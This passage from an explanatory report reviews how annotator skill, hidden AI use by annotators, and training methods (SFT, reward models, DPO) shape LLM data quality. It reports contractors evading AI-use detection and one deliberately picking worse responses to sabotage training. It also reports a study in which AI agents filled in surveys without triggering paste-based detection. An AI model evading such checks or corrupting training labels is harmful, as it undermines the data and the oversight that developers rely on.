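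A smaller study provides some evidence of how much experts' writing varies. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes clinicians in Britain each answered 24 patients' questions about readings from glucose monitors. A system that combined GPT-5.1 with medical guidelines answered the same 144 questions, and three clinicians rated each answer without knowing its source. The system's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5, and the clinicians' averaged 3.58. The largest differences were in empathy and in how easily a patient could act on the advice. Raters had major safety concerns in 0.7% of ratings for each source.

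Scores for the clinicians' answers were also more uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.90 compared with 0.57 for the system. Both answered the same questions, so harder questions alone do not explain the difference. But the system's average was close to the maximum of 5, which left less room for its scores to vary. Guo and colleagues also gave each patient case to only one clinician, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak writer or an awkward case. The results are consistent with Meta's remark about Llama 2 that even proficient annotators vary in how they write, but they do not show how far the best clinician was ahead of the worst.

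Professionals whose own answers would be worse than a model's might still improve the model's draft. In GDPval, models often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, and all of them sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A professional could correct many of these faults. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money professionals would save by trying a model first, but they assumed that a professional dissatisfied with the model's draft would do the whole task alone instead of editing it.

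These comparisons have experts write from scratch or judge finished work, so whether experts still improve on current models' drafts remains open. Testing this would require blind ratings of the same drafts before and after an expert revised them. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses from its models, and that it turns their comments into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. For this work, physicians need to notice missing context or excessive confidence, but they don't need to be able to write a better response themselves.

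### The expertise problem

An annotator's average score doesn't show how their skill varies by topic. A pharmacist may judge answers about warfarin very well and answers about tax poorly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) use the title phrase for the difficulty of learning from people whose reliability depends on both who they are and what they are judging.

Liu and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each annotator a single reliability number. Daniels-Koch and Freedman replace that number with a function of the two items under comparison. In the notation for responses, the probability that annotator $i$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

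$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(y_1,y_2)\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the annotator's reliability on that comparison and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the DPO loss. Suppose one response's reward is 3 higher than the other's. If the pharmacist's reliability is 1 on medicines and 0.1 on tax, the pharmacist picks the better response 95% of the time on medicines and 57% of the time on tax. A single reliability number would be too low for medicines and too high for tax. The training algorithm receives only the choices, so it has to infer where each person is reliable.

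Daniels-Koch and Freedman used a simulation to test whether choosing the most reliable teacher for each comparison improves training. They created four artificial teachers, each with a reliability of 1 at the centre of its speciality, falling along a bell curve away from it. The teachers compared short stretches of behaviour in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. A learning algorithm called PEBBLE was trained on their choices. When a random teacher judged each comparison, the average final reward was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When the most reliable teacher for that comparison judged it, the averages rose to 756 and 890.

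The improvement in walking is large compared with the variation between runs. The balancing result is less certain, because there were only five runs and their rewards differed widely. Some comparisons also fell between specialities, where no teacher was reliable. A question about whether a patient can sue over a missed drug interaction might pose a similar problem, since it needs both medical and legal knowledge. Choosing comparisons within one speciality helped in walking but hurt in balancing, unless the algorithm also favoured comparisons on which its reward models disagreed.

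The experiment gives the algorithm each teacher's reliability, which no developer knows directly. The size of the gain also depends on how narrow the researchers made the specialities, and neither task involves text. Real specialities may be narrow, judging by JudgmentBench, which let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. They skipped a task about disclosing the terms of a credit agreement 22% of the time, but never skipped an analysis of trial documents. A label such as "lawyer" may therefore be too broad for deciding who should judge a response.

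### Disagreement without a lack of skill

Most preference pairs have no reference label, so disagreement is often the easiest warning sign to measure. Experts judging work in their own field don't agree much more often than general annotators, as they should if disagreement mainly reflected a lack of skill. Both groups of OpenAI's contractors agreed among themselves about three-quarters of the time. The professionals who judged GDPval's tasks agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared AI answers to questions in their own specialities and agreed between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. Experts may face harder comparisons, so similar agreement rates don't imply equal skill, but they do make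 agreement a poor way to rank one group of annotators against another.

The way researchers ask a question also affects which items annotators disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better response in each pair. Two students judged each item. They strongly disagreed on about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices. The overlap between the two sets of contentious items was only 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical.

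Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so one student could reward helpfulness and another caution. The low overlap rules out the simple explanation that certain items are ambiguous however one asks. But inattention could also produce low overlap, because random lapses would fall on different items each time. No student repeated the task in the same format, so it is unclear how often this happened.

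Language models in the same study mostly agreed closely with each other but only moderately with the students, perhaps because models with similar training make the same errors.

On some questions, careful and well-informed people give different answers because their values differ. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a particular group, and defined the correct answer as the proportion of that group who found the comment toxic. An individual can only answer yes or no, so if 60% of the group find a comment toxic, a person who honestly answers "no" is 60 percentage points away from the group's view.

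For estimates of what a group thinks, Amin and colleagues divide the average squared error of $k$ combined answers into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

Here $V$ is the variance of individual errors and $\gamma$ is the correlation between them. Averaging more answers reduces only the last term, so bias and shared errors remain. Personal opinions from randomly chosen group members are unbiased estimates of the group average, but their $V$ is large. In the example, the average squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for one person and 0.06 for the average of four independent people. A model asked to estimate the group's percentage would do as well as those four people if it was typically off by about 24 percentage points. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own ratings.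 The model has an advantage here because it is answering a question about the group, and a single rater's distance from the average is a poor measure of that rater's skill.

Some of the Wikipedia workers who rarely matched the reference label for toxicity may have had a different threshold for what counts as toxic. Differences in values are less likely to explain why accuracy on the film reviews ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, because workers had to judge the reviewer's opinion of the film rather than give their own. Carelessness, misunderstood instructions or poor comprehension probably account for much of that spread.

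## Annotators who secretly use AI: field studies and reporting

Measurements of annotators' skill assume that annotators do their own work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an annotator hired to answer the warfarin question has been able to paste it into a chatbot and submit the reply a minute later. The developer then pays for a generated response and records it as the annotator's own, whether it is better or worse than what the annotator would have written.

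### Motives and weak checks

Annotators who are paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Unpaid duties and deadlines add to the pressure to work quickly. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, people who work for Outlier, a platform that supplies AI training, say it mostly doesn't pay for the hours they spend in training and meetings. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper report about a contractor who rated the output of Google's AI products and had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. These accounts explain why someone might use a chatbot, but neither shows that these workers did.

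Buyers have trouble noticing when annotators secretly use AI. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why preference data are harder to check than, say, labels on photographs. First, there is no true label to compare them with. Second, the data matter only for their effect on a model, and the model's performance reflects everyone's combined work, perhaps over months, so it is a poor measure of one person's effort. The paper treats the problem as a contract in which the company sets the terms and the annotator then chooses how much quality to deliver. It doesn't assume that annotators mean harm.

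### Mechanical Turk and Prolific in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, a task they expected to take four minutes. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost in retelling, so they already had 128 summaries from before chatbots were common. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 new summaries, and the researchers kept 46 after removing duplicates. A script in the web page recorded every keystroke, including copying and pasting.

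Ready-made detectors were poor at this task. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used the 128 old summaries and the 16 original abstracts as human examples. To get generated examples, they gave ChatGPT the same instructions the workers had received and collected 20 summaries of each abstract. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples held out of training, and on 97% when the abstracts were also held out.

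The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-generated. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) score above 50%, and 15 (33%) score above 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% comes from these two cutoffs and doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few summaries. Together, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures span 20% to 61%.

The classifier did not use the keystroke records, so Veselovsky and colleagues could check its results against them. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. This is weak support because, with 15 of 46 summaries flagged, five chosen at random would all go unflagged about 12% of the time. The pasted summaries are better evidence. In 13 of them, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the pasted text came from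 elsewhere. The classifier flagged 10 of these 13.

Four to six weeks later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a site that caters to academic researchers. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of generated summaries at 33% to 35%, depending on how they counted. To try to reduce it, they then divided 720 workers among nine combinations of requests and obstacles. Workers received no request, a mild request to use their own words, or a direct request not to use language models. They saw the abstract as ordinary text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or as an image.

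Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when workers got the direct request and the image. The mild request made no clear difference. Asking workers afterwards did not reliably identify the rest. Of the 31 workers who had left strong evidence of AI use, such as an implausibly short working time or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

The summaries that the classifier flagged were much more alike than the others (45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity), partly because the classifier selects text that resembles ChatGPT's. The flagged summaries also kept more of the abstracts' important keywords (40.1% against 31.2%), a measure that had correlated closely with people's ratings of quality in the 2019 study. Hidden AI use probably made the average summary better and the whole set less varied. Directly asking people not to use AI lowered keyword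 retention, even among summaries that the classifier labeled as human.

These figures are now out of date. The classifier learned to recognise text from 2023 models, and an image stops only chatbots that can't read images. ChatGPT became able to read them while the team was still writing up its results.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. The main comparison used about 50 American participants from each site. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something into every open-ended answer, or said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so the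 high figure may partly reflect a few people running many accounts.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. That is higher than the 8%, but both figures can be right, since many people may do this occasionally and few in any one survey.

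Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for a sentence, or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Even if a ban works, it could leave a developer with careless responses instead of uniform, competent ones.

Surveys of researchers also suggest that crowd workers use AI, but they measure how many researchers have noticed it, not how many workers do it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed were AI-generated. People worried about the problem were probably more willing to answer the survey. Of those 44 researchers, 57% excluded the suspect text, 27% kept it with a warning label,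 and 14% kept it with no special treatment.

AI use among crowd workers filling in a five-minute survey for $1.25 is a poor guide to AI use among specialists on long contracts. The evidence on commercial annotators comes from journalism.

### Contractors on OpenAI projects

The outlet 404 Media published two reports on OpenAI's contractors in September 2026. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes how a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several responses from ChatGPT. Since a model already writes the responses, a contractor who secretly used AI in this project would mainly be replacing human labels and comments.

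The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and on contractors who spoke anonymously. According to the documents, some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors must not use AI, and for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, the ban extends to Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers also may not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable". They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must never tell a contractor what aroused suspicion, since that would help people hide their AI use.

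The evidence on how often contractors break the rule comes from their own accounts, and none of them could have known the overall rate. One told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to be dismissed. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects said that people had lost their jobs over it. One of them admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. On workplace message boards, contractors often post an example and ask whether it is AI. One said the answer is usually yes, but those answers are only colleagues' opinions.

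Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people for OpenAI's projects. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. This is the firmest support for the contractors' story, because Mercor has reasons to play down the problem but acknowledges having a procedure for it. Mercor gave no numbers. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

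*Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an article in Albanian, describes similar admissions that *New Scientist* had reported by July 2026. Extracts in a forum thread started by a user called Infrapink quote a worker under the name Alice, who says only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another worker, Bob, says he used AI at Outlier before he was promoted to a job that included checking screenshots of workers' desktops for it. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but if Alice is right, vendors remove only the least careful AI users, and a count of dismissals would greatly underestimate how many contractors use AI.

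### Random and deliberately bad choices

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about a different problem. The contractor said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst response to sabotage training. Cox's report does not confirm this account or indicate how common such behaviour is.

Deliberately picking the worse response does more damage than picking at random. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, while a saboteur is wrong whenever they judge the pair correctly, so a skilled saboteur does more harm than an unskilled one. From the labels alone, sabotage would look the same as misread instructions, which probably explain the crowd worker who nearly always mislabelled Wikipedia comments. The contractor doubted that their own ratings made much difference, since hundreds of others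 were rating too. That is reasonable when several people judge each pair and the majority decides, but less so when one person's choice becomes the label.

### What reviewers can infer from style and speed

Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for repeated words, very fast work, and punctuation typical of AI, including too many em dashes. Researchers rely on much the same evidence. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen generated responses, 64% mentioned an AI-like style and 64% mentioned unusual speed. Only five people had used automatic detectors.

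Punctuation is weak evidence of AI use unless the reviewer knows how the person normally writes. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It*, Miranda (2026) describes being told repeatedly that their prose sounds like AI, though they picked up the em dash habit from a guide to writing nonfiction. A vendor could compare an annotator's new work with older samples, but only if it knew the annotator had written those samples.

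Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use, since a fast annotator may just be experienced or careless. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using a language model took 22% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users were slower, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6 for everyone else, but the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect the site, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else in the comparison was on Prolific.

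Xu and Malkin had two people read the answers and rate how likely each participant was to have used AI. The readers mostly agreed with each other and with the copy-and-paste records, but they accepted 11 participants whom the records had flagged and suspected six whom the records had not. Most of those six came from Prolific, where people generally wrote with more care. Copying and pasting doesn't prove AI use, since someone may draft answers in another program, so nobody knows how many of the readers' judgements were mistakes.

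How many accusations are false depends heavily on how common AI use is. If a share $p$ of annotators use AI, and reviewers flag a share $s$ of those who do and $f$ of those who don't, then the chance that a flagged annotator really used it is

$$P(\text{used AI} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of annotators who use AI and wrongly flag 5% of those who don't. If 83.7% of annotators use AI, as Xu and Malkin estimated for Mechanical Turk, 99% of those flagged did use it. At Prolific's 8%, only 58% did, so about two in five accusations fall on people who did their own work. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the researchers who had seen suspected AI use rejected the submissions, and 16% withheld payment. The rule against telling OpenAI's contractors what made reviewers suspect them makes evasion harder, but it also makes it hard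 for an honest contractor to contest an accusation.

Detecting AI use from keystrokes is also becoming harder. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can fill in web forms. Google's Gemini refused every time. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which the existing rules would detect. Anthropic's Claude entered text without any paste events, and completed the survey in 18 of 30 attempts even with copying and pasting disabled. Claude refused in all 30 attempts when the survey asked for answers without AI, so for now, asking stops some agents that can complete a survey with copying and pasting disabled.

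### When "human" data are partly generated

Annotators sometimes use AI openly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, annotators could consult ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other leading models under detailed guidelines. Language models also checked many of the more objective pairs before a person saw them. The resulting labels count as human, just as the labels of a physician working alone do.

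Hidden use is harder to allow for because nobody knows its size. Suppose a developer plans a dataset that is half human-written and half generated, and annotators secretly generated a third of the human half. The real mixture is two-thirds generated. Comparisons between human and generated data suffer as well. If a share $h$ of the "human" responses came from a model like the one that wrote the generated set, then

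$$\text{measured difference in average quality} = (1-h) \times \text{true difference}$$

With $h$ at one third, a true difference of 3 points would appear as 2. A study could then understate how much the source of a response matters. The Prolific summaries suggest that the true difference can be positive or negative.

Older datasets are less likely to contain text that annotators secretly generated with AI. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT and the crowd workers in Anthropic's 2022 paper finished their work before ChatGPT existed. For later datasets, a developer can know how much generated text it added on purpose, but not how much its annotators added. None of the researchers or journalists who investigated hidden AI use trained a model on the affected data, so the effect of hidden AI use on a finished assistant remains unmeasured.

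## Theory: what training does with responses of unequal quality

Theory can predict what training does with a mixture of good and bad responses, including mixtures that nobody has tested. The usual predictions assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any pattern in the data, and training that continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Real training does not meet these assumptions, and for DPO this affects the conclusion.

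### Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the mixture

Suppose several sources write responses to the same prompt $x$. Source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of them and writes response $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A response picked at random from the dataset then follows the mixture

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

The SFT loss on this prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(\bar f) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

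The first part, the entropy of the mixture, measures how varied the responses are, and training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model is from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the ideal result of SFT is a model that matches the mixture exactly. Such a model answers as if it had picked a source at random each time, in proportion to the sources' shares, and imitated that source.

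Suppose three people each write a third of the answers to yes-or-no questions about medicines, and they are right 90%, 60% and 50% of the time. The ideal model is right $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 67\%$ of the time, which is better than two of its writers but far below the best one. Giving the best writer half of the work and the others a quarter each raises the figure to 72.5%. To reach 90%, the developer would have to drop the two weaker writers.

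*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version, which holds for any way of scoring responses. It assumes that every source answers the same kinds of prompts and that prompts are assigned to sources at random. The average score of a mixture is then the average of the sources' scores, so a model that samples from the mixture cannot beat its best source.

The result also makes precise Meta's complaint that Llama 2 would learn its annotators' bad examples along with the good ones. If 5% of the demonstrations for the warfarin question leave out the bleeding warning, the ideal model leaves it out 5% of the time. Collecting more demonstrations from the same writers does not lower that rate.

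### How a model can beat all of its writers

Developers rarely use a model's probabilities exactly as training left them. They usually set a temperature $\tau$, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the model picks a response:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches 100%. In the example with three writers, the right answer has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1 and 80% at 0.5. At 0.25 it reaches 94%, which is higher than the best writer's accuracy, and near zero it is almost 100%.

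Zhang and colleagues call this "transcendence" and explain it as a majority vote. The model learns a mixture of its sources' answers, and sampling at a low temperature selects the one with the most support. This removes bad answers that only a few writers give, even though the model learned them during SFT.

The example assumes that mistakes are random lapses, so the best writer has a 90% chance of getting any given question right. But many real mistakes come from settled beliefs. Suppose each writer always gives the same answer to a given question, and one writer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A majority of the three is then right on 75% of questions, which is worse than the best writer alone. With ten writers of each kind, the majority is right on about 97%. When mistakes come from settled beliefs, a vote needs many writers, and 20 prolific crowd workers are better than three only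 if their mistakes differ.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with simulated experts. The test used a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model, GPT-2, could not have seen the answers before. Each expert believed the truth about some facts and a random falsehood about the rest, and wrote paragraphs stating those beliefs. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Most statements about a typical fact were false, but they named many different people and places while the true ones all agreed, so the true answer still got the most votes.

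Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human play by training small models on chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was 0.001. Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a small number of positions, where it removed blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning, averaged across positions, from 37.8% to 40.0%.

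A third model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too similar. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Players' moves in common positions did vary less as the rating limit rose, but three datasets are only limited evidence of the cause.

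These results weaken Meta's claim that its best annotators' writing ability limits the model. That limit applies to a model that samples from the mixture, but not necessarily to one at low temperature. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that a vote removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it produces solutions no expert could have found.

### When the vote goes wrong

Lowering the temperature removes scattered human errors, but like a vote, it helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose one model supplies 60% of the responses to the warfarin question and always writes "yes, with food", while people write the other 40% and always warn about bleeding. The trained model gives the warning 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 31% of the time at 0.5, and near zero it never does.

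A developer could reach this point unintentionally. If it deliberately generated 40% of its responses with a model, and annotators secretly used the same model for a third of the rest, the model's share would be 60%. A smaller share can be enough if people also make mistakes. Suppose the model writes 40% of the responses. If people are right 90% of the time, correct answers make up 54% of the total and still outnumber the mistake. If people are right only 60% of the time, correct answers fall to 36%, and the mistake is more common.

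Abreu and colleagues observe that non-experts often share misconceptions about a subject, so we cannot assume their errors cancel out. For example, the common advice to take a medicine with food might mislead many general annotators in the same way on the warfarin question.

Long answers raise another problem, because the theory treats each distinct response as a separate candidate. A chess move has one standard notation, but people can phrase a bleeding warning in hundreds of ways. If two-thirds of the responses contain the warning in 50 equally common wordings, each wording makes up 1.3% of all responses. A short wrong answer that appears word for word in 5% of the responses is then the most probable single response. Models generate tokens one at a time, so what they write depends on where the wordings diverge. Improvement at chess or on one-word facts therefore does not guarantee the same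 improvement in advice.

### Specialists who write about their own field

A model can surpass its sources without a vote among them if the people who know a subject write most of the responses about it. Abreu and colleagues let each source's share of the mixture vary by prompt, replacing $w_i$ with $g(i \mid x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ went to source $i$.

A pharmacist might be right 90% of the time about medicines and 50% about tax, and an accountant might have the opposite record. Both would score 70% on a test with equal numbers of questions from each field. If each writes half of the responses in each field, a model trained to imitate those responses also scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the responses in their own field, the model is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of the time in both fields, so it beats both writers' overall scores even at a temperature of 1.

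For two sources $a$ and $b$ whose average scores on a prompt are $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

For the model to improve, whoever is better at a prompt must, on average, also be more likely to have answered it, but meeting this condition does not guarantee an improvement. If the pharmacist were right 85% of the time about tax, the same division of work would meet the condition, but the model would score 85.5%, below the pharmacist's 87.5%. Assigning work by speciality helps most when each person is weak outside their own field.

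In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas, gave each simulated expert different strengths, and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. The model improved as experts wrote more about their own areas. With enough experts, it became almost perfectly accurate, even when each one knew only 1% of the facts. These scores probably combine the benefits of specialisation and voting, because the paper uses temperature zero by default.

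Some questions need knowledge that no single writer has, such as whether a patient can sue over a missed drug interaction. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version with questions that linked two facts known to different experts. A somewhat larger model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a method based on which names appear together. The model answered more than 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate fact first. A model can therefore combine knowledge from different writers, but this is much harder than choosing between their answers.

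### Reward models and unequal annotators

When annotators compare responses instead of writing them, their skill affects how large the quality gap appears. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an annotator with reliability $\beta_i$ picks the higher-reward response with probability $\sigma(\beta_i \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward.

Take a pair of responses about medicines and a pair about tax, each with a true gap of 1. An annotator with a reliability of 3 labels the first and picks the better response 95% of the time. An annotator with a reliability of 0.3 labels the second and picks the better response 57% of the time. A standard reward model assumes that everyone has a reliability of 1, so it explains these choices by the gaps alone:

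$$\sigma(\hat\Delta_{\text{medicines}}) = \sigma(3 \times 1), \qquad \sigma(\hat\Delta_{\text{tax}}) = \sigma(0.3 \times 1)$$

It infers a gap of 3 for medicines and 0.3 for tax. More labels from the same two people only make these wrong estimates more precise.

Both estimates still rank the better response higher, but their sizes matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose the penalty for drifting from the SFT model has strength 1 and the two responses in each pair start out equally likely. With the true gap, the ideal assistant would give the better response 73% of the time in both subjects. With the inferred gaps, it would do so 95% of the time for medicines and 57% for tax, which equals the annotators' accuracy in each subject. A weaker penalty reduces the harm. At a strength of 0.1, the figure for tax rises to 95%.

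Reward differences of the wrong size can also put responses in the wrong order, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Suppose a bleeding warning truly adds 1 to an answer's reward and brevity adds 0.5. The reliable annotator labels pairs that differ in brevity, and the unreliable one labels pairs that differ in the warning. The reward model then assigns 1.5 to brevity and 0.3 to the warning. Given a long answer with the warning and a short one without it, the model wrongly scores the short one higher, even though both annotators were right more often than wrong.

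If both annotators label the same pairs in equal numbers, the reward model learns from the average of their choices, and a true gap of 1 appears as 1.17. But a gap of 3 appears as only 1.78, because the unreliable annotator still picks the worse response 29% of the time. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better the best ones are. An annotator who deliberately picks the worse response has a negative reliability, and enough such annotators would reverse the ranking.

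If two annotators judge separate sets of pairs, a statistician cannot separate their reliability from the gap in quality between responses, because a reliability of 3 with a gap of 1 produces the same choices as a reliability of 1 with a gap of 3. If the two also judge some of the same pairs, the statistician can find that one is ten times as reliable as the other. Even then, an annotator may have low reliability because of different taste rather than lack of skill. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must first decide what they want to estimate, such as the average person's preference, the preference of a particular group or each individual's own.

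Unreliable labels are also worth much less. Liu and colleagues discuss Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. For an annotator whose reliability is known, one choice provides the following information about the gap:

$$I_i(\Delta) = \beta_i^2\,\sigma(\beta_i\Delta)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta_i\Delta)\big)$$

At a gap of 1, this is 0.41 for the reliable annotator and 0.022 for the unreliable one, so one label from the first is worth about 18 from the second. The advantage depends on sending each pair to the right annotator, as in the simulation by Daniels-Koch and Freedman.

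### What DPO converges to

DPO's optimum depends on the distributions of both the chosen and the rejected responses. For a single prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ that the rejected response is $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses are drawn independently. They find the optimum by differentiating the loss, but one can also find it by considering two responses, $a$ and $b$.

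Pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ appear in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference matches these frequencies:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(a) - s(b)]\big) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

From here on, $\beta$ is DPO's own parameter and has nothing to do with annotators' reliability. As before, $s(y)$ is $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Turning both sides into odds and taking logarithms gives

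$$\beta\,[s(a) - s(b)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Every pair satisfies this equation at once if $s(y)$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$ plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The derivation does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO makes a response more probable than it was under the reference model if the response appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. In effect, the reward for a response is how strongly it predicts the label "chosen". Anything that predicts the label raises this reward, whether or not it makes the response better. The same calculation applies to a separate reward model trained on these pairs, so reinforcement learning with that model has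 the same problem.

### A worked example with style and correctness

Suppose people wrote most of the chosen responses and models wrote most of the rejected ones, as happens when a developer automatically prefers human text to a model's output. Human style appears in 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, while correct content appears in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. Style and correctness are independent, the reference model produces all four combinations equally often, and $\beta$ is 1.

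| Kind of response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human style, correct | 54% | 4% | 13.5 | 68.4% |
| Human style, incorrect | 36% | 6% | 6.0 | 30.4% |
| Model style, correct | 6% | 36% | 0.17 | 0.8% |
| Model style, incorrect | 4% | 54% | 0.07 | 0.4% |

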